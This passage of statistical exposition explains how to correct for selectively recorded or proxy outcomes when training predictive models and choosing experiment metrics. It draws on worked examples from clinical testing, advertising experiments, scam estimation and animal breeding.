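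The same problem appeared in real data. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, emails raised the share who visited a shop's website by 6.09 percentage points. About 6.15% of visitors bought something, so the estimated increase in purchases based on visits alone would be $6.09 \times 0.0615 \approx 0.37$ points. The real increase was 0.495 points, because visitors who had received an email were also more likely to buy. In each of 500 trials, Chen hid most of the purchase records at random and estimated the effect from the rest. The index's interval contained the full-data result in only 7.2% of these trials, and the check flagged 11.4%.

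In samples of 30,000 people from a large advertising experiment, PPI++'s intervals contained the full-data result only 85% of the time, because very few people in the comparison group had bought anything. Chen still recommends PPI++ as the main analysis, with the index as a secondary check, when late outcomes are available for a random subset with enough events in each group.

A biased index can still be useful for deciding which changes to launch. Chen simulated a company running 200 small experiments, half of them on changes with no effect. Decisions based only on the available late outcomes missed 83.5% of the gains that perfect decisions would have produced, compared with 73.6% for PPI++ and 40.5% for the index. The index did better because it was precise enough to detect small improvements.

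Chen then made the early measurement point in the wrong direction in 10% of the experiments. The index still lost less than PPI++ (54.9% against 72.4%), but the average number of harmful launches rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per 200 experiments. A company choosing between website designs might accept more harmful launches in return for the smaller loss, but the index would be a poor rule for approving heart drugs, where one harmful launch can kill many people.

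### Ranking people and judging interventions

An early measurement can be poor at predicting individual outcomes and still be good for judging a treatment. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to test a proxy for these two uses separately. The package compares the proxy with the real outcome for individuals, then checks whether both lead to the same conclusion about an average or a treatment effect. It also checks whether the relationship between proxy and outcome holds across experiments, and whether the cases with known outcomes resemble the whole population.

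A team at Meta needed to know how its experiments affected nonpayment by customers, which takes at least 60 days to observe. A model could forecast nonpayment immediately, but its forecasts for individuals were too imprecise to justify relying on it. The team compared the treatment effects it forecast with the actual effects in 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments. The forecasts explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects and had the right direction in 23 of the 27 comparisons. (Meta altered the published figures to protect confidentiality but kept their relative sizes.) The team now uses the forecasts to decide whether to go ahead in about 300 experiments a year, and waits for the real outcome when it needs a precise effect size.

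Errors in individual forecasts can average out when groups are compared. Suppose a forecast is typically off by 10 units for each person, and the errors are independent and unrelated to treatment. If two groups of 10,000 people each are compared, the error in the difference between their averages is typically about 0.14 units.

Conversely, an early measurement can rank people well and still mislead about a treatment. Suppose that, in Chen's wrong-sign example, only the treatment and the early measurement affect the outcome. Within the treated and untreated groups, a lower measurement would always mean a better outcome, so the measurement would rank the people in each group perfectly. It would still make the treatment look harmful. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that a proxy can be used to judge an intervention.

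Which test matters depends on how people will use the model. A hospital choosing whom to examine for an existing disease mainly needs the model to rank patients well, while a hospital choosing between drugs needs a proxy that gets treatment effects right.

Both tests require cases that have known outcomes and resemble the population. Darmon and colleagues, another team at Meta, estimated how common scams were on a messaging platform. They had expert labels for about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but the labeled accounts came from a review queue in which suspicious accounts were heavily overrepresented. Experts judged 31.9% of the labeled accounts to be scams. After the team reweighted them to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%, which was still uncertain because few labeled accounts were typical of the platform.

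The team considered three proxies, one based on human review and two on language models, and rejected them all. The human-review proxy had agreed closely with the experts on the original sample, but after reweighting it caught only 17.3% of scams, and the other two caught about 30%. If the team had used the expert labels to correct the human-review proxy without first adjusting for how the accounts had entered the queue, the estimate would have been 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted figure.

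## Correcting an incomplete label instead of replacing it

The Meta team that estimated how common scams were kept expert judgment as its original target and adjusted for how accounts had entered the review queue. Developers of a predictive model can also keep the outcome they want to predict and use what they know about how cases got their labels to correct for the missing ones.

All such corrections rely on information or assumptions from outside the labels, because the labels alone establish very little. Suppose doctors test 30% of patients and 20% of the tests are positive, so that 6% of all patients have a confirmed case. If none of the untested patients is ill, the overall rate is 6%. If all of them are, it is 76%:

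$$0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\% \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 = 76\%.$$

The range is as wide as the share of patients without a label, here 70 percentage points, however many patients the records cover. Outside knowledge can narrow it. If specialists are sure that at most 30% of the untested patients are ill, the upper limit falls to 27%.

### Weighting the tested patients

Inverse-probability weighting uses tested patients to represent similar untested patients. The developer estimates each patient's chance of being tested, $e(x) = P(S=1 \mid X=x)$, then trains the disease model on tested patients, weighting each one by $1/e(x)$. If doctors test 10% of a certain kind of patient, each tested patient of that kind counts as ten. This corrects for selective testing if testing depends only on $X$ and every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.

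The first condition fails when doctors act on something the records leave out. In the earlier example of patients with identical records, 36% of tests came back positive although the true risk was 14%, because doctors tested 90% of patients with an unrecorded symptom and only 10% of the others. Weights based on the records are the same for all the tested patients, so the share stays at 36%. Out of 1,000 such patients, the tests would find 90 cases among those with the symptom and 4 among the rest. Weights that take the symptom into account give

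$$\frac{90}{0.9} + \frac{4}{0.1} = 140$$

cases per 1,000 patients, which is correct.

In general, weights that depend only on the model's inputs cannot change the share of positive cases among patients with the same inputs. They only change how much each kind of patient counts in training. That can help a model that is too simple to fit every kind of patient well, but a flexible model will learn the same risks as it would without weights.

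Schubert and colleagues tested this on simulated patients, using the settings under which selective testing had reversed the ranking of untested patients. They ran the simulation ten times, each time with 30,000 patients for training and 30,000 for evaluation. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

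| Training method | AUC among untested patients | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole disease, no weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Whole disease, weights from the ECG score alone | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Whole disease, weights from the true testing probabilities | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| Detectable disease only, no weights | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weights based only on the ECG score made no difference, but weights based on the true probabilities of testing, which also reflected the clinical sign that had led doctors to test, restored a useful ranking. Only the training weights required that sign; the model made its predictions from the ECG score alone. A hospital could therefore have doctors record their reasons for testing during a study, then use a model that doesn't require those reasons. But the researchers knew the true probabilities because they had set them. A hospital would have to estimate them and would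 not know whether it had recorded everything that mattered.

Weights can also be unstable even when the information behind them is complete. Chang and Wiens point out that doctors often follow sharp rules, testing only patients whose symptoms justify it. If doctors test one in 100 patients of some kind, that patient stands for all 100, and a single unusual result can change the estimate a lot. If they test no patients of that kind, there are no results to weight.

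### Comparing lenient and strict doctors

Hidden information is less of a problem if several people make the decisions and some of them test more readily than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, meaning it affects whether a case gets a label but has no other connection to the outcome. The method requires data on who made each decision. Assignment must also be as good as random among cases with similar records, as it sometimes is for judges.

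Suppose patients go at random to one of three doctors, so that each doctor sees the same underlying rate of disease.

| Doctor | Patients tested | Patients found ill | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 6% | 6–76% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 10–30% |
| C | 60% | 12% | 12–52% |

The true rate has to fit all three ranges, so it lies between 12% and 30%.

Getting a single number takes a stronger assumption. Doctor B tests 50 percentage points more patients than Doctor A and finds 4 points more cases, so about 8% of the extra patients are ill. The standard formula takes this as the rate for everyone:

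$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(SY, Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(S, Z \mid X)},$$

where $Z$ is now the doctor. In this example the answer must be wrong, because Doctor B's own tests found disease in 10% of patients. If doctors test the sickest people first, the extra patients whom a lenient doctor tests are healthier than average.

Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if, among patients with the same records, how much a doctor's leniency changes a patient's chance of being tested is unrelated to the patient's risk. That would be true if a lenient doctor raised every such patient's chance by the same number of percentage points, whatever symptoms the patient had. They think this assumption is often implausible, and offer a method that uses the ranges instead and trains a model to minimize its worst possible error.

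One experiment tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known repayment. It simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans they would have refused, partly because of a factor missing from the model's inputs. Weighting by the recorded inputs did about as well as no correction. The range-based method did better than either, and its advantage grew as the missing factor became more important. It also beat the single-number formula in the simulation designed to satisfy that formula's assumption, perhaps because the formula divides one noisy estimate by another.

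### Filling in the missing labels

Comparing doctors doesn't help when none of them tests a certain kind of patient. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed treating this agreement not to test as evidence. Their method labels cases negative if experts consistently decline to investigate cases of that kind, and relies on observed outcomes where experts disagree. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), extends the idea to experts who see different kinds of cases by estimating how much each expert's past decisions influence a model's predictions.

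The method assumes that experts who agree are right. In the follow-up paper's simulations, it worked under several kinds of shared bias, but the paper warns that learning from agreement may not always be desirable. For example, doctors test women too rarely for heart disease. If they all overlooked the same symptoms in women, the method would record the patients they missed as healthy.

Chang and Wiens fill in the missing labels with the model's own predictions. They use expectation-maximization, a general technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses. It starts from each patient's measurements, group (such as race), testing status and test result, if there is one:

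1. Train a disease model on the tested patients, and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of being tested.
2. Keep the results of tested patients. Give each untested patient a fractional label equal to the current predicted risk, such as 0.2.
3. Retrain the disease model on everyone, and repeat the last two steps until the predictions settle.

For each patient, the retraining step minimizes

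$$L(q, f) + q\,L(\tilde y, f\hat t\,),$$

where $L$ is the usual penalty for a poor prediction, $q$ is the label from step 2, $f$ is the new predicted risk and $\hat t$ is the estimated chance of a test. The recorded label $\tilde y$ counts untested patients as healthy. The second term lowers the predicted risk of untested patients, most strongly for those whom doctors would usually have tested. Patients from an undertested group therefore keep relatively higher scores.

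In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients and tested the healthier group twice as often. The new method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 when the researchers counted untested patients as healthy. Training on tested patients alone gave a higher median, 0.815, but its AUC fell as low as 0.623 under some relationships between measurements and disease, while the new method's never fell below 0.768. The new method also ranked patients in the two groups more equally.

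The researchers then used hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis, and hid results according to simulated testing rules. Their method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results. In both experiments, however, the simulated testing decisions depended only on information in the data, as the method assumes. The results therefore don't show how the method would perform if doctors also used information missing from the data.

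### Estimating how many cases went unrecorded

Some records contain reliable positive cases but no reliable negative ones. A diabetes diagnosis is usually right, while a missing diagnosis may mean good health or an undetected illness. Positive-unlabeled learning treats everyone without a diagnosis as a mixture of the two. Let $g(x)$ be the share of patients with inputs $x$ who have a recorded diagnosis, and $c(x)$ the share of true cases among them that doctors have recorded. The true rate is then $g(x)/c(x)$, and the chance that a patient without a diagnosis is ill is

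$$\frac{g(x)\,\big(1-c(x)\big)}{c(x)\,\big(1-g(x)\big)}.$$

Suppose 8% of one group and 4% of another have a diagnosis, but doctors have recorded 80% of the cases in the first group and only 40% in the second. The true rate of illness is therefore 10% in both groups. Among people without a diagnosis, 2.2% of the first group and 6.3% of the second are ill. A model trained on diagnoses would rank the first group higher for testing, while the corrected model would rank the second higher.

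Diagnoses alone aren't enough to estimate $c(x)$, since a recorded rate of 4% could mean that 4% of people are ill and all of them are diagnosed, or that 40% are ill and one in ten of them is diagnosed. The standard method assumes that $c$ is the same for everyone. Under that assumption, the correction raises every estimate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help a hospital choose whom to test. In UK Biobank, which tested every participant's blood, Jeong and colleagues found that $c$ varied with people's characteristics for all three conditions they examined.

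They could estimate $c(x)$ from those blood results and so measure how much a good correction would recover. As before, the table counts the undiagnosed people with disease-range results that each model found per 1,000 tests. All the models used the same reduced set of 115 inputs.

| Condition and method | Trained on diagnoses | After correction | Trained on blood results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, gradient boosting | 15.7 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
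| Diabetes, logistic regression | 15.6 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Kidney disease, gradient boosting | 14.3 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Kidney disease, logistic regression | 14.3 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Anemia, gradient boosting | 67.1 | 80.7 | 89.7 |
| Anemia, logistic regression | 56.8 | 74.1 | 73.3 |

With gradient boosting, the correction recovered about 60% of the loss for anemia and about 75% for kidney disease, but almost none for diabetes. With logistic regression, it recovered about half of the loss for diabetes and nearly all of it for the other two. Most of the gain came from estimating the risk of people without a diagnosis. Dividing by $c(x)$ alone, which estimates the rate among everyone, raised the anemia figure with gradient boosting only from 67.1 to 70.3.

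These figures are close to the best a hospital could expect, because the correction used blood results that hospitals usually don't have. A developer who had blood results for everyone would train on them and wouldn't need the correction.

### Labels that are wrong as well as missing

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, correct for false positives and false negatives in the label and for selection in past decisions at the same time. Their method uses the inputs, the past decision (such as whether to treat), the proxy label and the label's error rates under each decision. If $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $\beta$ the false negative rate under a given decision, then

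$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = (1-\beta)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid x) + \alpha\,\big(1-P(Y^*=1 \mid x)\big).$$

If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\beta$ is 30%, an observed rate of 34% implies a true rate of 40%. The method builds this adjustment into the training penalty and weights each case by the inverse of its chance of getting that decision.

A proxy's error rates can differ between decisions, as Guerdan and colleagues found when they reexamined health costs as a proxy for need. Among patients outside the care program, costs had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 39%. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64% and 13%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer supervision raised the bills of people in the program. Some of the difference may also reflect who enrolled, since the hospital chose patients partly by predicted cost.

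If developers don't know the error rates, they can work them out from two suitable facts about the outcome. For example, if a definitive test proves that some kind of patient is healthy, any positive labels among those patients are false, which gives $\alpha$. Developers can then use a known overall rate of disease to find $\beta$. The method assumes that error rates are the same for all cases under a given decision, and that no hidden information influenced both the decision and the outcome.

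Guerdan and colleagues simulated five combinations of error rates, with 60,000 cases each. A model trained on the true outcomes was about 77% accurate. The corrected model reached 73–75% when it had the true error rates but only 65–69% when it had to estimate them. The accuracy of a model that ignored label errors ranged from 51% to 75%. It did best when false positives and false negatives were equally common, because such errors don't change which outcome is more likely. In two of the five combinations it beat the correction with estimated rates, so correcting with poor estimates can be worse than not correcting at all.

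### Labeling a random sample

When designers randomly choose which cases to label, they don't need a theory of how doctors or moderators select cases, because the labeled and unlabeled cases differ only by chance, in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics.

In the example at the start of this section, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. Suppose the hospital tests 400 of the untested patients at random and finds that 40 are ill. The best estimate of the overall rate is then $6\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 13\%$, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 15%. No number of extra tests on patients chosen by doctors in the usual way would have justified this estimate.

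Designers can test high-risk patients more often, provided they set each patient's probability of being tested in advance and use those probabilities to weight the results. But if many of the chosen patients refuse the test, the selection problem returns.

Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when models can use blood results from only a random tenth of the training participants. For anemia, logistic regression trained on that tenth found 66.1 cases per 1,000 tests, compared with 56.8 for a model trained on everyone's diagnoses. Using the same tenth to correct the diagnoses gave 61.6. For diabetes and kidney disease, training on the tenth and using it to correct the diagnoses gave similar results. For kidney disease, the model trained on the tenth (14.2) was no better than the one trained on diagnoses (14.3).

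### Combining the sample with a model's predictions

A small random sample gives imprecise estimates, while a model can score every case but may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the sample to measure the model's average error. For a simple average, as *PERRY* (2025) writes it out, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big),$$

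with $N$ unlabeled cases and $n$ labeled ones. Suppose a model gives 100,000 untested patients an average risk of 12%. The hospital tests 500 others, chosen at random from the same population. The model had given these 500 an average risk of 11%, but 14% turn out to be ill. The model is therefore about 3 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 15%. The sample alone would have suggested 14%, but the model's scores indicate that the sample was slightly healthier than the population.

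When $N$ is very large, the uncertainty depends on the variance of the model's errors rather than the variance of the outcome. If the predictions account for half the variance in the outcome, the confidence interval is about 30% narrower, which would otherwise require twice as many tests.

The interval is valid no matter how poor the model is, but a very poor model can make it wider than an interval from the labeled sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by using the data to decide how much weight to give the predictions. If no model exists yet, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to train one on the labeled sample and still correct for its errors.

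All of these methods still need a suitable sample. If doctors chose the labeled cases, the model's errors on them may differ from its errors elsewhere. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the methods can be extended to labels that are missing at random, but this again requires assuming that the records contain everything that influenced both labeling and the outcome.

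The correction also doesn't improve every estimate. Salerno and colleagues estimated voter turnout by race in Florida, using race predicted from surnames and the actual race of a random 20% of voters. The correction reduced the error from 0.96 percentage points to 0.02 for White voters and from 1.71 to 0.58 for the "other" group, but increased it slightly for Black voters, from 0.10 to 0.18.

Prediction-powered inference estimates averages, so it does not identify which patients are ill. Its main use here is to measure a disease rate, or a model's error rate, across the deployment population.

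### Checking a model on an outcome recorded for everyone

Hospitals can't catheterize a random sample of patients just to check a model, but they can compare its predictions with a second outcome that is recorded for tested and untested patients alike. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did this in their work on heart-attack testing. Someone with an untreated blockage is more likely to have a heart attack or die in the following weeks, so if the model is right about untested patients, those with high scores should have more of these events. The untested patients with the highest predicted risk had them at about seven times the average rate.

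The same kind of check revealed the reversed ranking in the ECG study. The reversal also appeared under a narrower definition of an event. When Schubert and colleagues counted only events with a positive troponin test, the three models trained on catheterized patients had AUCs of 0.385 to 0.497 among untested patients.

A check like this can support or undermine a ranking, but it can't establish how many people have the disease, because 30-day events are too imperfect a substitute for it. The results are also harder to interpret among tested patients, because treatment may have prevented events in patients whose disease the model correctly predicted. The occlusion model, for example, had an AUC of 0.709 for 30-day events among untested patients and 0.633 among catheterized patients.

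The second outcome must not depend on the same decision to look for the condition. Deaths meet this requirement, but later diagnoses do not. In UK Biobank, later diagnoses favored the anemia model that was worst at finding people who were already anemic.

### When correction is better than a narrower target

In the ECG simulation, a model with correct weights and a model with a narrower target produced the same ranking (AUC 0.638). The weighted model had the better Brier score (0.183 against 0.214) because it estimated the risk of the whole disease, while the narrower model left out the cases an ECG can't detect. Correction is therefore preferable when people need an accurate overall risk and the designers know what determined who got a label. It is also the only option of the two when the labels don't distinguish between kinds of disease.

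Without that knowledge, a narrower target is usually safer. Weights based on incomplete records left the ranking reversed, and the designers would have seen no sign of this in the tested patients. Choosing a narrower target requires knowing which part of the disease the inputs can reveal, but a second outcome can help to check that choice.

The right correction also depends on how expensive and risky it is to obtain the missing labels. A blood count is cheap and nearly harmless, so a hospital looking for undiagnosed anemia can test a random sample of patients and train on the results, without modeling its doctors' past decisions. The definitive test for coronary disease is invasive, so the hospital may have to settle for predicting only the part of the disease that shows on an ECG.

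## When a narrower target predicts the outcome better

A hospital that predicts only the coronary disease visible on an ECG will miss some patients but get a more reliable ranking. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how ill the patients it selects turn out to be. Under simple assumptions, designers can compare two targets by how strongly each model's score correlates with the outcome of interest across the deployment population.

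### The average outcome of the selected cases

Suppose a program has room for the fraction $p$ of cases with the highest scores. Rescale the score $f$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with $Y^*$, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two are jointly normal, both follow bell curves and the average outcome rises in a straight line with the score:

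$$E[Y^* \mid f] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma f.$$

The average outcome of the selected cases therefore depends on their average score. For a bell curve cut off at $z$, that average is the height of the curve at $z$ divided by the fraction above it, which is written $i(p)$. The top 10% lie above $z = 1.282$, where the height is 0.1755, so $i = 0.1755/0.10 = 1.755$. The selected cases exceed the overall average by

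$$E[Y^* \mid \text{selected}] - \mu = i(p)\,\rho\,\sigma.$$

If two scores are used to select the same fraction of the same population, $i$ and $\sigma$ are the same for both, so selecting on the score that correlates more strongly with the outcome gives a higher average outcome.

In a hypothetical example, a direct score comes from a model trained on selectively recorded measurements of the outcome itself, and a narrower score comes from a model trained on one well-observed part of the outcome. The direct score's correlation with the outcome is 0.50 among labeled cases but only 0.15 in the whole population, where the narrower score's correlation is 0.35. Patients in the top 10% by the direct score would average $1.755 \times 0.15 = 0.26$ standard deviations above the population mean, compared with $1.755 \times 0.35 = 0.61$ for the narrower score. On a severity scale with a mean of 50 and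 a standard deviation of 10, those averages are 52.6 and 56.1. A developer who assumed that the correlation of 0.50 held for the whole population would have expected an average of 58.8 from the direct score and chosen it.

The ECG models of Schubert and colleagues showed the same kind of reversal. The model predicting the broad diagnosis performed better among catheterized patients, but the model predicting occlusion infarction performed better among untested patients. Among the 10% of untested patients whom the occlusion model scored highest, serious cardiac events were about 2.4 times as common as among untested patients overall.

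The formula depends more on a straight-line relationship between score and outcome than on bell-curve distributions. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) recounts how the psychologist Hubert Brogden showed that a correlation directly measures the benefit of selection if the relationship is a straight line and the score and outcome have similarly shaped distributions. The broad ECG model did not meet the first condition, because events were more common at both ends of its scores than in the middle. A correlation near zero would therefore have hidden some information in its highest scores.

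### Why the direct label has to be flawed

A narrower target cannot win if the direct label is accurate and complete and there is plenty of data. Let $m(X) = E[Y^* \mid X]$ be the best possible prediction of the outcome from the inputs. For any other score $g(X)$ computed from the same inputs,

$$\mathrm{corr}(g, Y^*) = \mathrm{corr}(g, m)\times\mathrm{corr}(m, Y^*).$$

This does not require normal distributions, because the part of the outcome that $m$ fails to predict is uncorrelated with everything computed from $X$. The first factor is at most 1, so the second, which the inputs set, is a ceiling. If the ceiling in the example is 0.40, the narrower score reaches 88% of it and the direct score reaches 38%.

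A flexible model trained on enough accurate, unselected labels approaches $m$. So a narrower target can do better only when the direct labels are selective, systematically wrong or too few to learn from. Purely random noise in the labels only increases the number of cases a model needs.

### Learnability times validity

Designers often judge a narrower target $T$ separately on how well a model can predict it and how closely it tracks the outcome. The target's learnability is the correlation between score and target, and its validity is the correlation between target and outcome, both measured in the deployment population. In the example, the narrower score's 0.35 could come from a learnability of 0.70 and a validity of 0.50.

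Multiplying them gives the right answer only if, among cases with the same value of $T$, the score has no remaining correlation with the outcome. The full relation is

$$\rho_{fY^*} = \rho_{fT}\,\rho_{TY^*} + \rho_{fY^*\cdot T}\sqrt{(1-\rho_{fT}^2)(1-\rho_{TY^*}^2)},$$

where $\rho_{fY^*\cdot T}$ is that remaining (partial) correlation. When it is zero, the product makes it easy to see what would have to change for the direct label to win.

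| Situation | Direct score's correlation | Narrower score's correlation | Gain from top 10%, direct / narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.15 | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.61 |
| Testing is less selective | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.61 |
| Testing is random and labels are plentiful | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.61 |
| Narrower target misses more of the outcome | 0.15 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.25 |
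| Inputs reveal less of the narrower target | 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | 0.26 / 0.22 |

In the last two rows, even the poor direct score predicts the outcome better than the narrower target does. A target that every record contains is of little use if it is only weakly related to the outcome or if the model can't predict it.

The remaining correlation is often not zero. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' example, arrests stand in for criminal behavior, and the validity of future arrests as a measure of future behavior is 0.40. The link strengths in their example give the following correlations.

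| Inputs | Learnability | Learnability × validity | Actual correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood policing | 0.406 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Adding the policing data reduces the correlation by about four fifths, because policing affects arrests but not behavior. A developer who multiplied the two numbers would expect the correlation to nearly double and would add the data. For the smaller model, the product underestimates the correlation, because past arrests reflect past behavior, which is related to future behavior whether or not that future behavior leads to an arrest.

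The product is therefore safest for comparing targets when a model's errors have nothing to do with the outcome.

### The same rule in animal breeding

Breeders have long faced a version of this choice. They want to improve one trait, such as resistance to a disease, but may do better by selecting animals on another trait that is easier to measure. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genes an animal can pass on, and its square root, $h$, is the correlation between an animal's measured trait and the genetic value it passes on. The genetic correlation $r_A$ describes how closely the genetic values for two traits go together. For a desired trait $X$ and a substitute $Y$, the lecture notes of Walsh (2018), *Selection on Multiple Traits*, give the ratio of progress from indirect selection to progress from direct selection as

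$$\frac{\text{indirect response}}{\text{direct response}} = \frac{i_Y\,r_A\,h_Y}{i_X\,h_X},$$

where each $i$ is the same constant as before, known to breeders as the selection intensity. The product $r_A h_Y$ is validity times learnability.

Suppose disease resistance has a heritability of 0.10, a blood measurement has a heritability of 0.50, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.60. At equal selection intensity, progress on resistance is proportional to $\sqrt{0.10} = 0.32$ when breeders select on resistance and $0.60 \times \sqrt{0.50} = 0.42$ when they select on the blood measurement. They would therefore make about a third more progress on resistance by selecting on the blood measurement alone. If the genetic correlation were below 0.45, they would do better to select on resistance itself.

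The geneticist D. S. Falconer used this comparison to ask whether farmers should select animals in a different environment from the one the breed will live in. He treated performance in the two environments as two correlated traits and concluded that indirect selection can work better but "seldom" will, because it requires a large increase in heritability. This is a good reason not to assume that an easily measured substitute is better. But $h$ cannot be negative for the breeder's direct measurement, whereas a model trained on selectively tested patients can rank the other patients in reverse order. In that case, even a mediocre narrower target is an improvement.

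Selection intensity can also differ between the two options. Walsh's example is a trait that breeders can measure in only one sex, which limits how strictly they can select. In a hospital, one score may require an input that few patients have. Suppose a program has 100 places and can use either a score that requires an ECG, which has a correlation of 0.35 with illness but covers only 500 patients, or a score based on routine records, which has a correlation of 0.20 and covers 10,000. Groen Kennisnet's table for breeders, *From selected proportion to selection intensity*, gives an intensity of 1.400 for the top 20% and 2.665 for the top 1%. The gains are $1.400 \times 0.35 = 0.49$ and $2.665 \times 0.20 = 0.53$ standard deviations, so the weaker score does slightly better. This assumes that the 500 patients are no sicker on average than the rest. If doctors order ECGs for sicker patients,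 the difference in average illness has to be added to the first figure.

### An outcome that is recorded but noisy

The direct measure can also lose when nobody selected the cases, if it is noisy enough. Companies encounter this when they choose which measurement should decide their experiments. The cases are now experiments rather than people, and the outcome is the true effect of each change on what the company cares about. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

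$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{correlation between the true effects}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance}/\text{signal variance}}}.$$

The signal variance is how much the proxy's true effects vary between experiments, and the noise variance is the sampling error in measuring one of them. Only the noise variance shrinks as an experiment gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose one proxy has a correlation of 0.9 between true effects and a ratio of noise variance to signal variance of 8, and another has a correlation of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.44. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.50, but in an experiment 16 times as large they are 0.73 and 0.59, which makes the first proxy the better choice.

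When a company can measure the outcome as well as a narrower target, it can combine them. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) did this for a group of Netflix experiments that aimed to increase "plays" but could measure effects on "clicks" far more precisely. Relative to sampling error, effects on clicks varied about six times as much as effects on plays. The best decision rule put all the weight on clicks below about 2 million people per group, 52% at the median size of about 5 million, and about 10% at 25 million. At every size, this blend had the highest expected return, and clicks alone did better than plays alone.

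That precision can also lead to useless changes being launched. In Chou's simulations, a rule based only on an imperfect proxy led to more of these launches as experiments grew, because larger experiments detected real effects on the proxy that didn't improve the outcome.

### Many proxy labels and a few true ones

Designers who have a small number of true outcomes and a plentiful proxy can train on both. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) compares several ways of doing this, with clicks on hotel listings as the proxy and bookings as the outcome. Because there are few bookings, a model trained on them alone is unbiased but imprecise. Training on clicks makes the model precise but biased, since people look at expensive hotels that they won't book.

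In Bastani's linear version, a model assigns a coefficient to each of $d$ inputs. The correct coefficients for the outcome are those for the proxy plus a vector of differences, $\delta$, only $s$ of which are nonzero. The data contain $n$ true outcomes with noise $\sigma$ and $N$ proxy labels with noise $\tau$. The table gives the total error in the coefficients, leaving out constants and logarithms.

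| Training method | Main source of error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes only | Variance from a small sample | $d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Proxy labels only | Bias, which more data cannot reduce | $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + d\tau/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Averaging the two models, or training on both with extra weight on true outcomes | A compromise between bias and variance | The smaller of the two above |
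| Bastani's two-step method | Variance in estimating a few differences | The larger of $s\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and $sd\tau/\sqrt{N}$ |

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences. The first three rows give lower bounds on the worst-case expected error, and the last row gives an upper bound on the error. Data scientists told Bastani that they often use averaging and weighting, but these two methods improve on the better single-source model by at most a constant factor.

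The two-step method first trains a model on the proxy. It then adjusts the coefficients to fit the true outcomes, with a penalty on every departure from the proxy model, so most coefficients stay the same. If only two of 100 inputs relate differently to bookings than to the proxy, the second step uses the true outcomes to correct two coefficients instead of estimating all 100, and the designer does not need to know in advance which two.

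Models predicting clicks and bookings for 2.2 million hotel listings shown to Expedia users were nearly the same except for price, which discouraged bookings much more than clicks. Bastani repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 listings, too few to train a good model on bookings alone. The two-step method closed about half the gap in AUC between the best alternative and a model trained on bookings in the full dataset. It identified price as a source of bias in roughly 70% of the samples.

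The method also worked when the proxy was the same diagnosis in other hospitals. Bastani predicted diabetes for 301 patients of one provider using data from 980 patients of two larger ones. Rates of diabetes were similar (13% and 14%), but the larger providers had recorded obesity in 5.6% of patients and the smaller one in 0.9%, even though body mass index did not differ significantly. A recorded diagnosis of obesity therefore meant something different in the two datasets, and the method often adjusted the coefficient for that diagnosis.

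When Bastani simulated differences spread across all the inputs, the two-step method was only slightly better than weighting. The two-step method also requires the true outcomes to be representative. If doctors chose which patients had a definitive test, the second step would adjust the model toward the tested patients and could bring back the bias that the proxy had avoided.

### How many true outcomes a comparison needs

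Designers can estimate each score's correlation in the deployment population from a random sample of true outcomes. With $n$ cases, the standard error of an estimated correlation is approximately

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

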